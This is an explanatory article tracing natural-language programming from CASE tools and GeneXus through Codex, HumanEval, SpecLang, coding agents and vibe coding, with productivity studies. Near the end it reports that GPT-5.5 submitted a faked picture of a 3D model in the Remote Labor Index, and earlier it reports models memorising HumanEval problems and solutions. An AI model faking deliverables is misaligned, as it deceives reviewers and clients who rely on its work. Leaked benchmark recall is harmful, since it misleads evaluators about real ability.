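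In the 2010s researchers increasingly replaced hand-written translation rules with neural networks trained on sentences paired with code. Pimenova and colleagues say the networks did best where a machine could check the answer, as in turning questions into SQL. The networks could handle more varied wording than the rules could, but the database still determined what a question could mean.

### Keeping a model above the code

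A separate line of work kept formal notation but used little English. Fourth-generation languages, popular in the 1980s, let people describe a report or a data-entry screen without writing out the steps that produce it. Pimenova and colleagues quote the promise of these languages as "programming without programmers". Tools for computer-aided software engineering, or CASE, went further and generated programs from models of a firm's data and rules. This worked only if people made every change in the model, because code edited by hand no longer matched the model, and generating the code again could erase the edits.

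GeneXus, a product from Uruguay, is the clearest case of people building software without reading the generated code. According to *The Obsolescence of High-Level Code* (Di Santi, 2026), developers using it maintained a data dictionary, business rules, transactions and reports, and did not read the COBOL, Java, C# or RPG that it generated. For an invoice, a developer would list the number, date, customer and items. GeneXus worked out which database tables were needed, then created them along with the screens and code for using them. When the developer added a field, it also generated a program to move the existing data into the new tables.

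This was reliable because the model could contain only constructs that the vendor had planned for, and because the generator was deterministic, so the same model always gave the same code. Di Santi describes the result as "correctness by construction", which is a fair description of the translation from model to code but not of the model itself. If a developer entered the wrong discount rule, the generated program would apply that rule exactly as entered.

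The fixed constructs also limited what GeneXus could build. It suited business applications because most of them store records, check them against rules, and print reports. Such a model has no ready-made construct for an unusual scheduling method or the physics of a game, so somebody has to program these step by step. Di Santi, who wants AI agents to generate low-level code from a frozen specification, acknowledges that agents accept a much wider range of descriptions but lose the guarantees that came from the fixed model.

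GeneXus shows that replacing ordinary source code and programming in natural language are separate ideas, though the phrase "programming in English" combines them. Decades before language models, developers who used it maintained a formal model instead of ordinary source code. They fixed their programs by changing that model, so it was in effect their source code.

### Brooks's arithmetic

Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, gave a general reason to expect limited gains from all such tools. In *No Silver Bullet* (1986), he divided the difficulty of software into two kinds. Essential difficulty is working out what the program must do and how its data, rules and parts fit together. Accidental difficulty is expressing those decisions in a programming language and making them run on a particular machine. In the shop owner's case, deciding whether a cancelled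 order counts is part of the essential difficulty, while knowing that Python writes 90 days as `timedelta(days=90)` is part of the accidental difficulty.

Brooks predicted that no single development would bring a tenfold improvement in productivity within a decade. A tool that removed all accidental work could bring that improvement only if such work took at least nine-tenths of the total time. If it took half, removing it would double productivity. Brooks thought that earlier advances, above all high-level languages, had already removed much of the accidental work, and in 1995 he guessed that it made up about half of the remaining work, or less.

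Brooks's arithmetic is sound, but it assumes that the tool does none of the essential work. That was true of COBOL and mostly true of NLC, whose users still had to devise the method and phrase it. A tool that fills in unspecified details, such as whether cancelled orders count, does part of the essential work, well or badly, so the nine-tenths limit doesn't apply to it. Somebody may have to check those details, however, which takes time that Brooks's fraction doesn't include.

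Brooks also discussed automatic programming, the old hope of generating a program from a statement of the problem. He quoted the software design researcher David Parnas, who called the term "a euphemism for programming with a higher-level language" than programmers had at the time. Parnas argued that people usually have to specify the method of solution as well as the problem. NLC's longest published example supports this. It replaces a page of PL/I with twelve English sentences, but only someone who already knew the method could have written them, because they include instructions to compute "the product of the entry which corresponds to q in the p row" and another entry, then divide by p.

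Brooks allowed exceptions, such as programs that generate sorting routines or solve differential equations. In those fields, a few parameters describe the problem, many methods are known, and there are explicit rules for choosing among them. Excel's Flash Fill is a later, similar exception, which *What is it like to program with artificial intelligence?* (Sarkar, Gordon and colleagues, 2022) cites as a commercial success. When someone with a column of full names types "A. Lovelace" beside "Ada Lovelace", Flash Fill searches a small language of text operations for a program that fits the example, then applies it to the other rows. The user doesn't have to specify a method or write any English.

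## Models that turn a description into source code, 2020 to 2024

Inform 7, Flash Fill and the other narrow successes worked because their designers had first limited what a request could mean. Language models have no such limit, yet in 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 could write simple Python programs without having been trained for that purpose. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) reported the results of training models from the same family, which OpenAI named Codex, on far more code.

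The training data came from 54 million public repositories, the project folders that programmers share on the website GitHub. After the team removed files that looked machine-made, 159 gigabytes of Python remained. Billions of times during training, the model is given some text and has to assign a high probability to the token, or fragment of text, that actually came next. Many Python functions begin with a docstring, a note in English about what the code after it does. To predict that code well, the model has to make use of the English. It therefore learns from examples the kind of links between English words and operations that the designers of NLC wrote into a dictionary.

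Here is one of the problems that the team gave Codex, slightly shortened, with a correct continuation in the last two lines:

```python
def solution(lst):
    """Return the sum of the odd elements in even positions.
    solution([5, 8, 7, 1]) ==> 12
    solution([30, 13, 24, 321]) ==> 0
    """
    return sum(x for i, x in enumerate(lst)
               if i % 2 == 0 and x % 2 == 1)
```

At the end of the docstring, the model computes a probability for every token it could add. Suppose `return` gets 0.8 and `total`, which would begin a longer program with a loop, gets 0.2. The software picks one, and the model computes new probabilities from the longer text. Picking `total` can also lead to a correct program, since a loop can compute the same sum. The model would otherwise go on to write another function, so the team cut off its output at the first sign of one.

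A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a less likely token. The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, for example, stay the same at a temperature of 1 and become about 0.94 and 0.06 at 0.5. At 0, the software always picks the most likely token.

These models produce ordinary source code. The Python interpreter runs it as if a person had typed it, and the code has no link back to the English description. GitHub Copilot, the best-known product built on Codex, inserted such code at the cursor in a programmer's editor. Sarkar and colleagues noted that programmers could edit an accepted suggestion like any other code.

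### HumanEval and pass@k

The problem above comes from HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 problems that Chen's team wrote by hand because Codex's training data already included published solutions to many existing ones. Each problem has a function's first line, a docstring, a correct solution, and an average of about eight tests. The team counted a program as correct if it passed the tests, even if it looked nothing like their own solution.

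In the example, "even positions" is ambiguous because the count could start from zero or from one. The first sample answer, 12, shows that it starts from zero, since the odd numbers in even positions are then 5 and 7. Counting from one, the answer would be 1. Codex got this problem right in about 17 percent of attempts. Many HumanEval descriptions include sample answers like these, but the shop owner's sentence about lapsed customers has none.

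Since one prompt can give many programs, the team needed a score that allowed for several attempts. They defined pass@k as the chance that at least one of k programs passes all the tests. To estimate it, they generated n programs for a problem, counted the c correct ones, and calculated

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. They then averaged the result over all the problems. If 3 of 10 programs are correct, there are 45 ways to choose two of them, and 21 of those pairs contain only wrong programs. So pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, or about 0.53, while pass@1 is 0.3. The simpler formula 1 − (1 − 0.3)² gives 0.51, which is too low because it allows for drawing the same wrong program twice.

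Chen and colleagues generated 200 programs per problem. The largest Codex model solved 28.8 percent of the 164 problems with one attempt, or about 47, and GPT-3 solved none. With 100 attempts, Codex solved about 70 percent. This figure counts a problem as solved if any of the 100 programs was correct, and finding that program requires tests. A version with extra training solved 37.7 percent with one attempt and 77.5 percent when the tests picked the best of 100. When the team instead picked the program to which the model had given the highest average probability, the score was 44.5 percent, so much of the gain from extra attempts depended on the tests.

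Codex also handled long descriptions badly. On test problems built by chaining simple steps, such as converting a text to lowercase and removing every third character, each additional step divided its pass rate by two or three. A person who can program two such steps can usually program ten. In another problem, Codex had to subtract 4 from two of four numbers and then return the product of all four. It subtracted 4 from only one of the two and did not return the product.

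HumanEval's original tests were too lenient and let some incorrect programs pass. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) introduced HumanEval+, which has the same problems but stricter tests, and models' one-attempt scores fell by as much as 19.3 percent.

HumanEval is now a poor measure of how well a new model programs. Strong models solve nearly all of it, and some had the answers in their training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four recent models by letting them keep writing after they had solved a HumanEval problem. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other problems from the benchmark word for word, along with the official solutions and even a misspelling of "example". In all, it reproduced 96 percent of the problems. Its score was 100 percent, but fell to 3.7 percent when reproduced problems earned no credit. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base reproduced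 74 percent of the problems, and the other two models 7 and 9 percent. The adjusted score is harsh, since a model might be able to solve a problem it has also memorized, but the original score doesn't distinguish solving from recall.

### Descriptions by people who are not experts

The programmers who wrote HumanEval's descriptions had a correct solution at hand. Most people who might want to program in English do not, and early models' results depended heavily on how a request was worded. Haldar's *LLMs are compilers* describes a test of Copilot on problems from introductory courses. Copilot solved about half of them from the original descriptions and 60 percent of the rest after someone reworded the description, so about three in ten of all the problems depended on knowing how to reword it.

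In 2022, Sarkar and colleagues reviewed early studies of professional programmers using tools that generate code from descriptions. The programmers liked the tools, but laboratory studies found no strong effect on how fast or how correctly they worked. The main difficulties were wording the request and checking the code. Sarkar's group also watched people with little programming experience use such tools on spreadsheets. These users had trouble with both tasks and with understanding the generated code.

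Michael Xieyang Liu, Sarkar and others studied the wording problem more closely in 2023, calling it "abstraction matching". Codex could not reliably handle a request as general as "find our lapsed customers". Asking it to select the rows whose last order is before 2 March was specific enough, but a beginner has no way of knowing that. Their system ran Codex's Python on a spreadsheet and then translated the code back into plain English steps, worded in the way Codex handled best. Users could edit these steps and run them again. In an experiment with 24 people, those who used this system came away with a better understanding of what the model could do and how to word requests for it than those who were given general advice on phrasing. NLyze had also restated its programs in English, but mainly so that users could check them.

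StudentEval, which Hannah Babe and colleagues published in the same year, collected 1,749 prompts from 80 students who had taken a single Python course. The students saw examples of what a function should do, described it in English for the model, and could try again if the resulting code failed its tests. When the researchers ran the same prompts many times, some that had succeeded for a student usually failed, and vice versa, so those students had gotten the wrong idea, by chance, of which wording worked.

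In a larger experiment in 2024, 120 beginning students at three institutions struggled to write and revise prompts, even though the problems were at their level and software told them whether the code was right. One explanation was that they lacked the technical vocabulary. Francesca Lucchetti and colleagues tested this in *Substance Beats Style* by changing the technical terms in students' prompts and rerunning them. Vocabulary mattered less than whether the prompt contained the necessary information. Students who had left something out often reworded the prompt slightly and never added the missing fact. Miller had also found in 1981 that his students' vocabulary caused less trouble than their omissions.

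All these experiments used models that are now several generations old, so their success rates are weak evidence of how models perform in 2026. Current models can handle much vaguer requests, which has probably made abstraction matching easier. Missing information is a more lasting problem, because a better model can fill a gap only if common sense or the examples indicate the answer. In the closest later evidence, the 2025 experiment by Pickering and colleagues, programmers still wrote somewhat better descriptions. Useful comparisons are also scarcer than the amount of research suggests. *Understanding the Human-LLM Dynamic* (Etsenake and Nagappan, 2024) reviewed 88 user studies, 27 of which mixed beginners with experts and never examined how expertise affected the results.

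### The comparison with a compiler

Despite the imperfect results, Haldar argued that a language model is best seen as a compiler from English to a language like Python. Programmers once wrote assembly language, a readable form of the processor's instructions, and stopped when compilers became good enough. He expected models to become equally reliable, after which nobody would need to look at the Python either.

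In *Can Language Models Replace Compilers?*, Loukides (2024) accepted that early compilers had bugs and that programmers read the assembly language to find out why a program had gone wrong. But over time the source code became what he and the programmer Kevlin Henney call a "repository of determinism", the layer where a programmer can read exactly what the computer will do. Loukides argued that a prompt can't serve this purpose, because the model may generate a different program each time.

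Haldar's *But LLMs are not deterministic!* calls the objection in its title "not even wrong". Engineers have always built reliable systems from unreliable parts. For instance, the software that runs a program may free memory at unpredictable moments or translate parts of the program while it runs. People who program with models can likewise use detailed specifications, tests and human checks to get dependable results.

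He is right that randomness alone doesn't decide the question, but an English request lacks the rules that define a correct result in his examples. Tidying up memory may change when a Python program finishes, but the rules of Python still determine what it should print, so an engineer can tell when the software has made an error. No rule determines whether a customer who cancelled her only order "has not ordered". A more capable model would make better guesses about what the owner meant, but her sentence would still have no single defined meaning, though tests can supply part of one, case by case.

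People in this dispute tend to confuse three properties. Repeatability means that the same input gives the same output. Predictability means that a person can tell from the input what the output will do, and what an edit to the input will change. Preservation of meaning means that the input has a defined meaning and the output conforms to it.

A system can have one of these properties without the others. If a service removed all randomness, the shop owner would get the same program each time, but that program might still count cancelled orders as orders. She also couldn't be sure that changing "customer" to "client" would leave unchanged how the program treats cancelled orders. Loukides points out that setting the temperature to 0 helps only while the prompt and the model both stay the same, and that programmers rewrite prompts precisely because they want something different. A compiler can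 be unrepeatable without causing harm, since a new version may produce quite different processor instructions that still preserve the program's meaning.

*VeriLadder* (2026) measured how much the code for a circuit can vary while its behavior stays the same. Two models used a hardware description language to rebuild circuits from the same written specifications. For the 1,012 designs that both models rebuilt, the typical similarity between their code was only 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, yet a verification tool confirmed that each version behaved the same as the original circuit. The check required an original circuit to compare with, and every version passed because the researchers left out the 448 designs in the sample that one or both models failed to rebuild.

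Programmers also correct a model's Python by hand, which they don't do with a compiler's output because the next compilation would erase the correction. Once they have corrected the Python, regenerating it from the prompt would bring back the error. Loukides concluded that at some point they have to stop regenerating and treat the code as the source. Haldar cites observations that developers tend to avoid debugging generated code and instead rework the prompt or write the code themselves, though even then they keep code in the end. Sarkar and colleagues compared the new tools with compilation, searching for code online and pair programming, and concluded that none of these adequately described the tools.

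Some critics overstate the problem of ambiguity. T̪alapu argues in *LLMs are not compilers or interpreters* that checks on the model's work don't help, because people write the checks in natural language too and they are just as ambiguous. But a Python test that expects no email for a particular invented customer is unambiguous, although it covers only that customer.

Henniger, Chong and Amin (2026), in *Djinnlang*, show what it would take to make the comparison exact. A programmer using their language, Djinnlang, writes only a formal specification, and a model writes the code. To specify the largest number in a list, the programmer states that the result is in the list and that no number in the list exceeds it. The model must then prove three things, which a separate program checks:

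- If two results both satisfy the specification for the same input, they are equal.
- Every allowed input has some result that satisfies it.
- The generated code always produces such a result.

If the programmer forgot to say that the result must be in the list, then for the list 2, 5, 3 both 5 and 900 would satisfy the specification. The first proof would be impossible, and Djinnlang would reject the text instead of letting the model choose. Once all the proofs succeed, nobody needs to read the code, and anyone can regenerate it without changing the results, though its speed may differ. The programmer can still specify the wrong thing, as with any compiler, and a bug in the checking program could let incorrect code through.

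Djinnlang is good evidence that a model can be part of a compiler, but weaker evidence that a model can compile English. Henniger and colleagues replaced natural language with a formal language that leaves out how to solve the problem. To use it, the shop owner would first have to define "three months" and "ordered".

### Running one prompt several times

Without such proofs, anyone who regenerates code depends on how much the model's output varies. Most of the variation comes from choosing tokens at random, and a service can repeat the same choices by starting its random number generator from the same value. But some services give users little control over this randomness. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that GPT-5, for example, doesn't let users set the temperature.

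Even at temperature 0, the same prompt can produce different answers. Computers round fractions, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. In Python, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and every later token is then based on different text. In the passage that Willison (2025) quotes from *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Thinking Machines Lab blames mostly the changing load on the servers. A server processes several requests together, and the number in the batch can affect the order of the additions. The usual explanation was that many processors work at once and finish in an unpredictable order, but the paper found this incomplete, because a graphics processor that multiplies the same tables of numbers a thousand times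 gets exactly the same result each time.

Engineers can prevent this by using the same order of additions for every batch size, but doing so slows generation. In one measurement in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request for repeatable output cut the speed of the whole batch by 56 percent. That may be why services mostly reserve the technique for debugging and verification.

Ouyang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation*, measured how much ChatGPT's programs differ when it is given the same problem repeatedly. They sent each of 829 programming problems to ChatGPT five times and compared what the five programs did on the tests.

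| | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 48% | 18% |
| APPS (mostly interview problems) | 51% | 27% |
| CodeContests (competition problems) | 76% | 44% |

The percentages are the share of problems with no test on which all five programs agreed. For 40 percent of the HumanEval problems at temperature 1, one program passed every test and another failed every test. These numbers probably exaggerate how often the programs reflected different interpretations of the problem, since a single mistake can make a program crash on every test. They still show that one successful attempt was weak evidence that the next would succeed.

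Newer models also succeed at a task on one run and fail at it on the next. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave models 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or processing a refund. The models carried out the tasks with software tools instead of writing a program. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5 percent of its attempts but completed only 47.5 percent of the tasks all 20 times. Qwen3.8-27B completed 89 percent of the tasks at least once and 11 percent every time.

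A model given the same coding task several times may succeed on some attempts and fail on others. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on code for finite element analysis, a method of simulating physical structures. GPT-6 Astra had a 93.5 percent chance of at least one success in three attempts, but only a 68.8 percent chance of three successes. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 90.6 and 65.9 percent. Individual results can vary even when the average is steady. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* ran GPT-5 three times on 43 requirements. In each run, about 96 percent of its test cases were valid, but the number of valid test cases changed between runs for 10 of the requirements.

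Coding agents make many such choices in a row. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran six combinations of agent and model 52 times each on one task, improving a program that predicts flight delays. Results varied more between runs of a typical combination than between the averages of the six combinations. Someone comparing two combinations using three runs of each would have picked the worse one 28 to 44 percent of the time.

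These experiments all score the results against known right answers. Two programs for the shop owner could pass all her tests and still treat cancelled orders differently, and the scores would not reflect that difference. For requests that leave a lot unspecified, the scores therefore understate how much the behaviour can change when somebody regenerates the code.

### SpecLang

GitHub Next, GitHub's research group, tried maintaining programs as English descriptions, while most people kept the code that models wrote. In its *SpecLang*, a research prototype for building mobile apps, the developer maintains a structured prose document, which GitHub Next calls "the main source of truth" for the program, and rarely looks at the code. GitHub Next calls this method "prose code" and warns that it still requires people to "think like a programmer".

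The document can be vague where the developer doesn't care. One sample line specifies only two buttons at the bottom, "Cancel" and "Submit", and leaves the model to work out what they do. Another sample describes a page that repeatedly checks a server for a task's progress. It lists the fields in the server's reply and defines what to assume if the reply is empty, which is the kind of unusual case the shop owner forgot.

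In SpecLang, a developer can start with one sentence asking for an app that shows posts from the website Hacker News. SpecLang expands the sentence into a short document describing a home page, a header and a list of posts, then generates a working app. If the developer adds that the author's name should be on the right and saves the document, SpecLang regenerates only the part of the app that the change affects. The app appears beside the text, so the developer can see the result at once and keep adding detail until it looks right.

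GitHub Next regenerated only the affected parts to save time, which also keeps the model from making new guesses about everything else. But the old guesses exist only in the code. If someone deleted the code and regenerated the whole app, the "Cancel" button might do something new, although nobody had edited the document. GitHub Next wanted SpecLang to point out the model's important decisions and let the developer "pull back" those decisions into the document, but listed this as future work.

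GitHub Next also left open how people should debug a document. They might jump from a sentence to the code it produced, which would mean looking at code again, or ask the model how it had understood the sentence. The live preview works only for programs with something to look at. The group had no equivalent for a library of text-handling functions, where an error might not show up until another program used it. The idea of maintaining the prose returned with CodeSpeak and other tools from late 2025.

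## Coding agents and vibe coding since 2025

GitHub Next wanted developers to keep the prose and rarely look at the code. With most of the tools that became popular from 2025 on, people instead keep the code and ask an agent in English to change it.

With early versions of Copilot, the programmer had to run the suggested code to find out whether it worked. In *From Code-Centric to Intent-Centric Software Engineering*, De La Cruz (2026) describes coding agents as a second wave of tools, which can plan, search a repository, edit several files, run tests and repair what fails. The model inside an agent still only produces text, but some of that text is a command to a tool, such as to open a file or run the tests. The software around the model carries out the command, adds the result to the text, and has the model continue. This repeats until the model writes an answer that contains no command.

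### One request, step by step

Suppose the shop owner's Python program now sits in a repository with the rest of the shop's code and a test suite. She types, "People who opened an account but never ordered should get the email too." The agent's work might go like this:

1. Her sentence doesn't name a file, so the agent searches the repository for `send_email`. It finds the command in the files for receipts, password resets and lapsed customers.
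2. It reads the file for lapsed customers and finds the line `if order_dates and max(order_dates) < cutoff:`. The words `order_dates and` keep out customers who have no orders.
3. It deletes those words, leaving `if max(order_dates) < cutoff:`, and writes a test with an invented customer who has never ordered.
4. It runs the tests. The new one crashes with a `ValueError`, because an empty list has no latest date. In a language such as Rust, the agent would run the compiler before the tests and get many of its error messages from there.
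5. It reads the error and tries `if not order_dates or max(order_dates) < cutoff:`. The new test passes, but an old one now fails. Some time ago, somebody decided that customers who cancelled their only order should get no email, and wrote a test for it.
6. It changes the line to `if not customer.orders or (order_dates and max(order_dates) < cutoff):`, and all the tests pass.
7. It commits the change, which means recording it in version control with a short note, and tells the owner that the program now includes customers who have never ordered.

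The owner hadn't mentioned cancelled orders. Without the old test, the agent might well have stopped at its second attempt, and everyone who had cancelled their only order would have started getting the email. The final version also has a new problem, which is that somebody who opened an account yesterday will get an email about a three-month absence. The owner's sentence, taken literally, includes that person, and no test fails. A careful agent would ask her whether she meant to include new accounts.

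### Why the route is indirect

The agent uses the owner's sentence only once, to choose an edit. After the agent commits that edit, the code determines who gets the email.

Suppose that next month she types, "Make it six months." She doesn't need to mention customers, emails or orders, because the code already contains those details. The agent finds the 90-day cutoff and changes only that. Unsubscribed customers stay off the list and the dates stay in London time, since both rules are in the code.

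For the same reason, her requests don't fully specify the program. If she collected them all and gave them to an agent with an empty folder, it would have to guess again wherever an earlier agent had guessed, and it might guess differently. Her requests therefore change the program indirectly, through a series of edits to the code. The advantage of editing the code over regenerating it from a description is that old decisions stay in force without anyone restating them. But the only record that an owner who can't read code can consult is of what she asked for, not of what the program does. She can ask the agent to explain the code, but she has to trust the explanation.

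Tang, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Direct Instruction and Summary-Mediated Prompting in LLM-Assisted Code Modification*, tried using plain-language explanations of code to edit programs. They gave 15 developers, ten of them graduate students, a tool for changing a selected piece of code. Users could type an instruction, or they could have a model summarize the code in one to three sentences, edit the summary, and have the model change the code to match. The developers worked on three 20-minute tasks, mostly with software libraries they barely knew, and could switch between the two methods.

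Participants preferred direct instructions for changes that were urgent, simple or clearly defined. They used summaries when the code was unfamiliar or complex, or when they wanted to avoid bugs. Summaries took longer to read but gave them the right technical terms and more control over the code they wanted to leave alone. They also asked to see which words of a summary matched which lines of code, and for summaries to stay consistent. Tang and colleagues wanted to observe how people work, so they did not run a controlled comparison of the two methods.

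The code is still the maintained artifact even when a user changes a program by editing an English summary, because the tool writes that summary from the code on request. For the shop's program, it might write, "Emails an offer to subscribed customers whose last order was more than 90 days ago." The owner could change 90 to 180. The sentence leaves out how to treat cancelled orders and which time zone to use, so the model has to take those from the existing code.

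### Vibe coding

Karpathy's post of February 2025 described a way of using these tools without reading the code. He accepted every change the model proposed, pasted error messages back in without comment, and advised people to "forget that the code even exists". He thought this was fine for throwaway weekend projects. The agent still reads the code before each edit, even though no person does.

The idea spread quickly. Pimenova and colleagues found that a Reddit forum for vibe coding opened six days after the post and had about 156,000 members by September. They analysed 46 Reddit threads and 88 LinkedIn posts and interviewed 11 people who had tried it. Many described what psychologists call flow, being so absorbed in a task that one loses track of time. Flow depends on steady feedback, which vibe coding provides because nearly every request produces something to look at. Trust in the model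 affected whether people handed it whole tasks or built the program together with it, and it also helped them stay in flow.

The same people complained about specifying what they wanted, unreliable results, waiting for the model, debugging, reviewing code and working with others. Vibe coding was supposed to let people forget the code, but the complaints about debugging and code review suggest that some still had to work with it. The study can't show how often vibe coding succeeds, because enthusiasts are probably overrepresented. The researchers chose many of the posts for their popularity and found some of the interviewees through the vibe coding forum.

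By January 2026 Karpathy was applying the idea to more than weekend projects. "I really am mostly programming in English now," he wrote, in a post quoted in Scientific American's *Software is becoming something you speak into existence*. Boris Cherny of Anthropic, which makes the agent Claude Code, wrote that "pretty much 100%" of his team's code came from the agent. In the terms of the first section, both statements are about requests for code, and Cherny's figure is a share of the code his team produced.

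### What professional programmers gain

In early 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI models, ran a randomised trial of how much these tools speed up experienced programmers. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, paid 16 developers $150 an hour to work on open-source projects. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on them for an average of five years. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on each of the 246 tasks. When AI was allowed, developers mainly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

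After adjusting for the difficulty of the tasks, the researchers found that developers took 19 percent longer on average when AI was allowed. A task that took an hour without AI would take about 71 minutes with it. Before the study, the developers expected AI to cut that hour to about 46 minutes, and afterward they still believed it had cut it to about 48. Experts in economics and machine learning had forecast even larger time savings than the developers had.

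Earlier experiments had found that AI assistance made programmers faster, by 56 percent in one where they wrote a basic web server. Becker and colleagues object that this task is unlike most programming work and that the models' training data probably included many similar servers. They also distrust studies that count lines of code or submitted changes, because AI can increase both without more work getting done.

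The developers' setting was also unusual in a way that probably favoured working without AI. Someone with five years on a project can often make a change about as fast as they can describe it, and a description tends to leave out standards that everyone on the project knows. Fewer than half of the developers had used Cursor before. The researchers warned that the result might not apply to other settings or later models.

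Later models seem to help more, but measuring how much has become harder. METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. After more than 800 tasks, METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced the time tasks took by 18 percent for the returning developers and 4 percent for the new ones, though both margins of error included no effect. It considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent said they had held back tasks for this reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people, and developers who worked on something else while an agent ran found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

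People report much larger gains in surveys. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and their median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. Their median estimates of how much AI had increased the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. Respondents could have answered both questions honestly if they used AI for work they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an interactive dashboard for data that a plain table would have covered. METR's staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave lower estimates of value than any other group. METR was able to check the public work of two people who reported gains of at least tenfold, and it concluded that both were exaggerating.

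In November 2026, for *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, so nobody had to work without AI. Participants had eight hours to speed up a script that trains a language model further. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. This is a sizeable improvement between models, but it doesn't show how using either model compares with working without AI.

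Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used company records from 718 firms up to March 2026 to compare those that adopted AI tools early with those that adopted them later or not at all. After a firm adopted coding agents, its programmers added 30 percent more lines of code and submitted 23 percent more changes for review. But the number of completed tasks and projects did not rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12 percent. Reviews took longer, involved more comments and led to more revisions.

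In *Let's talk about LLMs*, the web programmer James Bennett (2026) quotes a software executive's example of the same problem. An agent writes a change in 3 minutes instead of 30, but a colleague still takes five hours to review it, so the total time falls from 330 minutes to 303, or about 8 percent. Bennett also cites a 2026 report from CircleCI, a company that runs other firms' tests. CircleCI found that about 70 percent of attempts to add changes to a project's main version succeeded, the lowest rate in over five years.

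Asking for code changes in English adds review work. The team keeps the code, so somebody has to decide whether each change is good enough, and making the request in English doesn't speed up that decision. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) cites evidence that the added work falls on a shrinking group of experienced reviewers. The paper also cites a controlled experiment in which later developers had no more trouble extending code written with AI than other code, so the code isn't necessarily worse.

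Some of the disagreement among these studies comes from what they measure. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) counted 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes in the research, and a typical study used five. They concluded that coding assistants can help, but how much depends on the setting. For anyone trying these tools, METR's most useful finding may be the gap of about 40 percentage points between the developers' estimates of the effect on their speed and the measured effect. Newer models can change how fast developers work, but they don't obviously make developers better at judging their own speed.

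### Working from a written brief

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the original promise, because the person only writes the description. It contains 240 projects, most of which freelancers had completed for pay. Each consists of a written brief, any files needed for the job, and the professional's finished work. Half took the professional more than 11.5 hours. An agent gets the brief and the files, and trained human reviewers compare its work with the professional's. The agent's score is the percentage of projects in which its work was at least as good and a reasonable client would accept it.

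The best agent scored 2.5 percent in October 2025. Claude Fable 5 scored 16.1 percent in July 2026, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anthropic announced a newer version, Fable 5.2, in November, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that it improved in coding, reasoning and vision.

The agents' tools also improved over this period. In July, a second agent acted as a demanding client. It opened the finished files, compared them with the brief point by point, and sent the work back until it was satisfied or the budget ran out. The budget for each project was up to $150 for Fable 5 and $50 for the other models. The index therefore measures a model together with its tools and budget.

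The Remote Labor Index mostly measures work other than programming. Its projects include architecture, product design, video and data analysis as well as games and web applications. Mazeika and colleagues left out back-end development, which is work on the part of a program that runs on a server, because reviewers couldn't easily judge it in a web browser. They also left out projects that required talking to people. The freelancers supplied the briefs for their own finished jobs, which ensured that the necessary information was there. Somebody had therefore already worked out everything the job required and written it down, which is what the shop owner finds hard.

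Judging the results is difficult even with a complete brief. In July, the Center for AI Safety, which helped create the index, tried using AI reviewers, and these gave GPT-5.5 nearly three times the score that human reviewers did. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted a faked picture of a 3D model, and only someone who opened the 3D model could tell that the picture was fake. A client who liked the picture would have accepted the work without opening the model, and people judge results in vibe coding in roughly the same way.

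Results also depend on the standard used to judge the work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from her employer, the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees, even though two were the highest-scoring models on Epoch's general index of AI ability.

### People who cannot program

The shop owner can't read what the agent writes, as the developers in METR's trials could, or recognize a complete brief, as the freelancers behind the index could. The best evidence that she might still succeed comes from people like Deni Ellis Béchard, who wrote the Scientific American article. With earlier tools, including Windsurf and Replit, he often got stuck on problems that better coders could easily have solved. With Claude Code he made several websites. Whenever something went wrong, he described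 the problem and the agent fixed it.

Websites suit this method well because the person who wants one can see most of its faults. Béchard had practised with other tools first, and one writer's successes can't show how many people give up.

Some faults in an application aren't visible to the person testing it. In spring 2025 Matt Palmer, who worked for Replit, and a colleague scanned 1,645 web applications that people had made by describing what they wanted to Lovable, a rival product. In 170 of them, about one in ten, strangers could access users' information, such as names and email addresses, because the databases lacked proper rules about who could read what. An owner who logs in to test such an application sees her own data, and everything appears to work. To find the fault, she would have to know to try reading somebody else's data.

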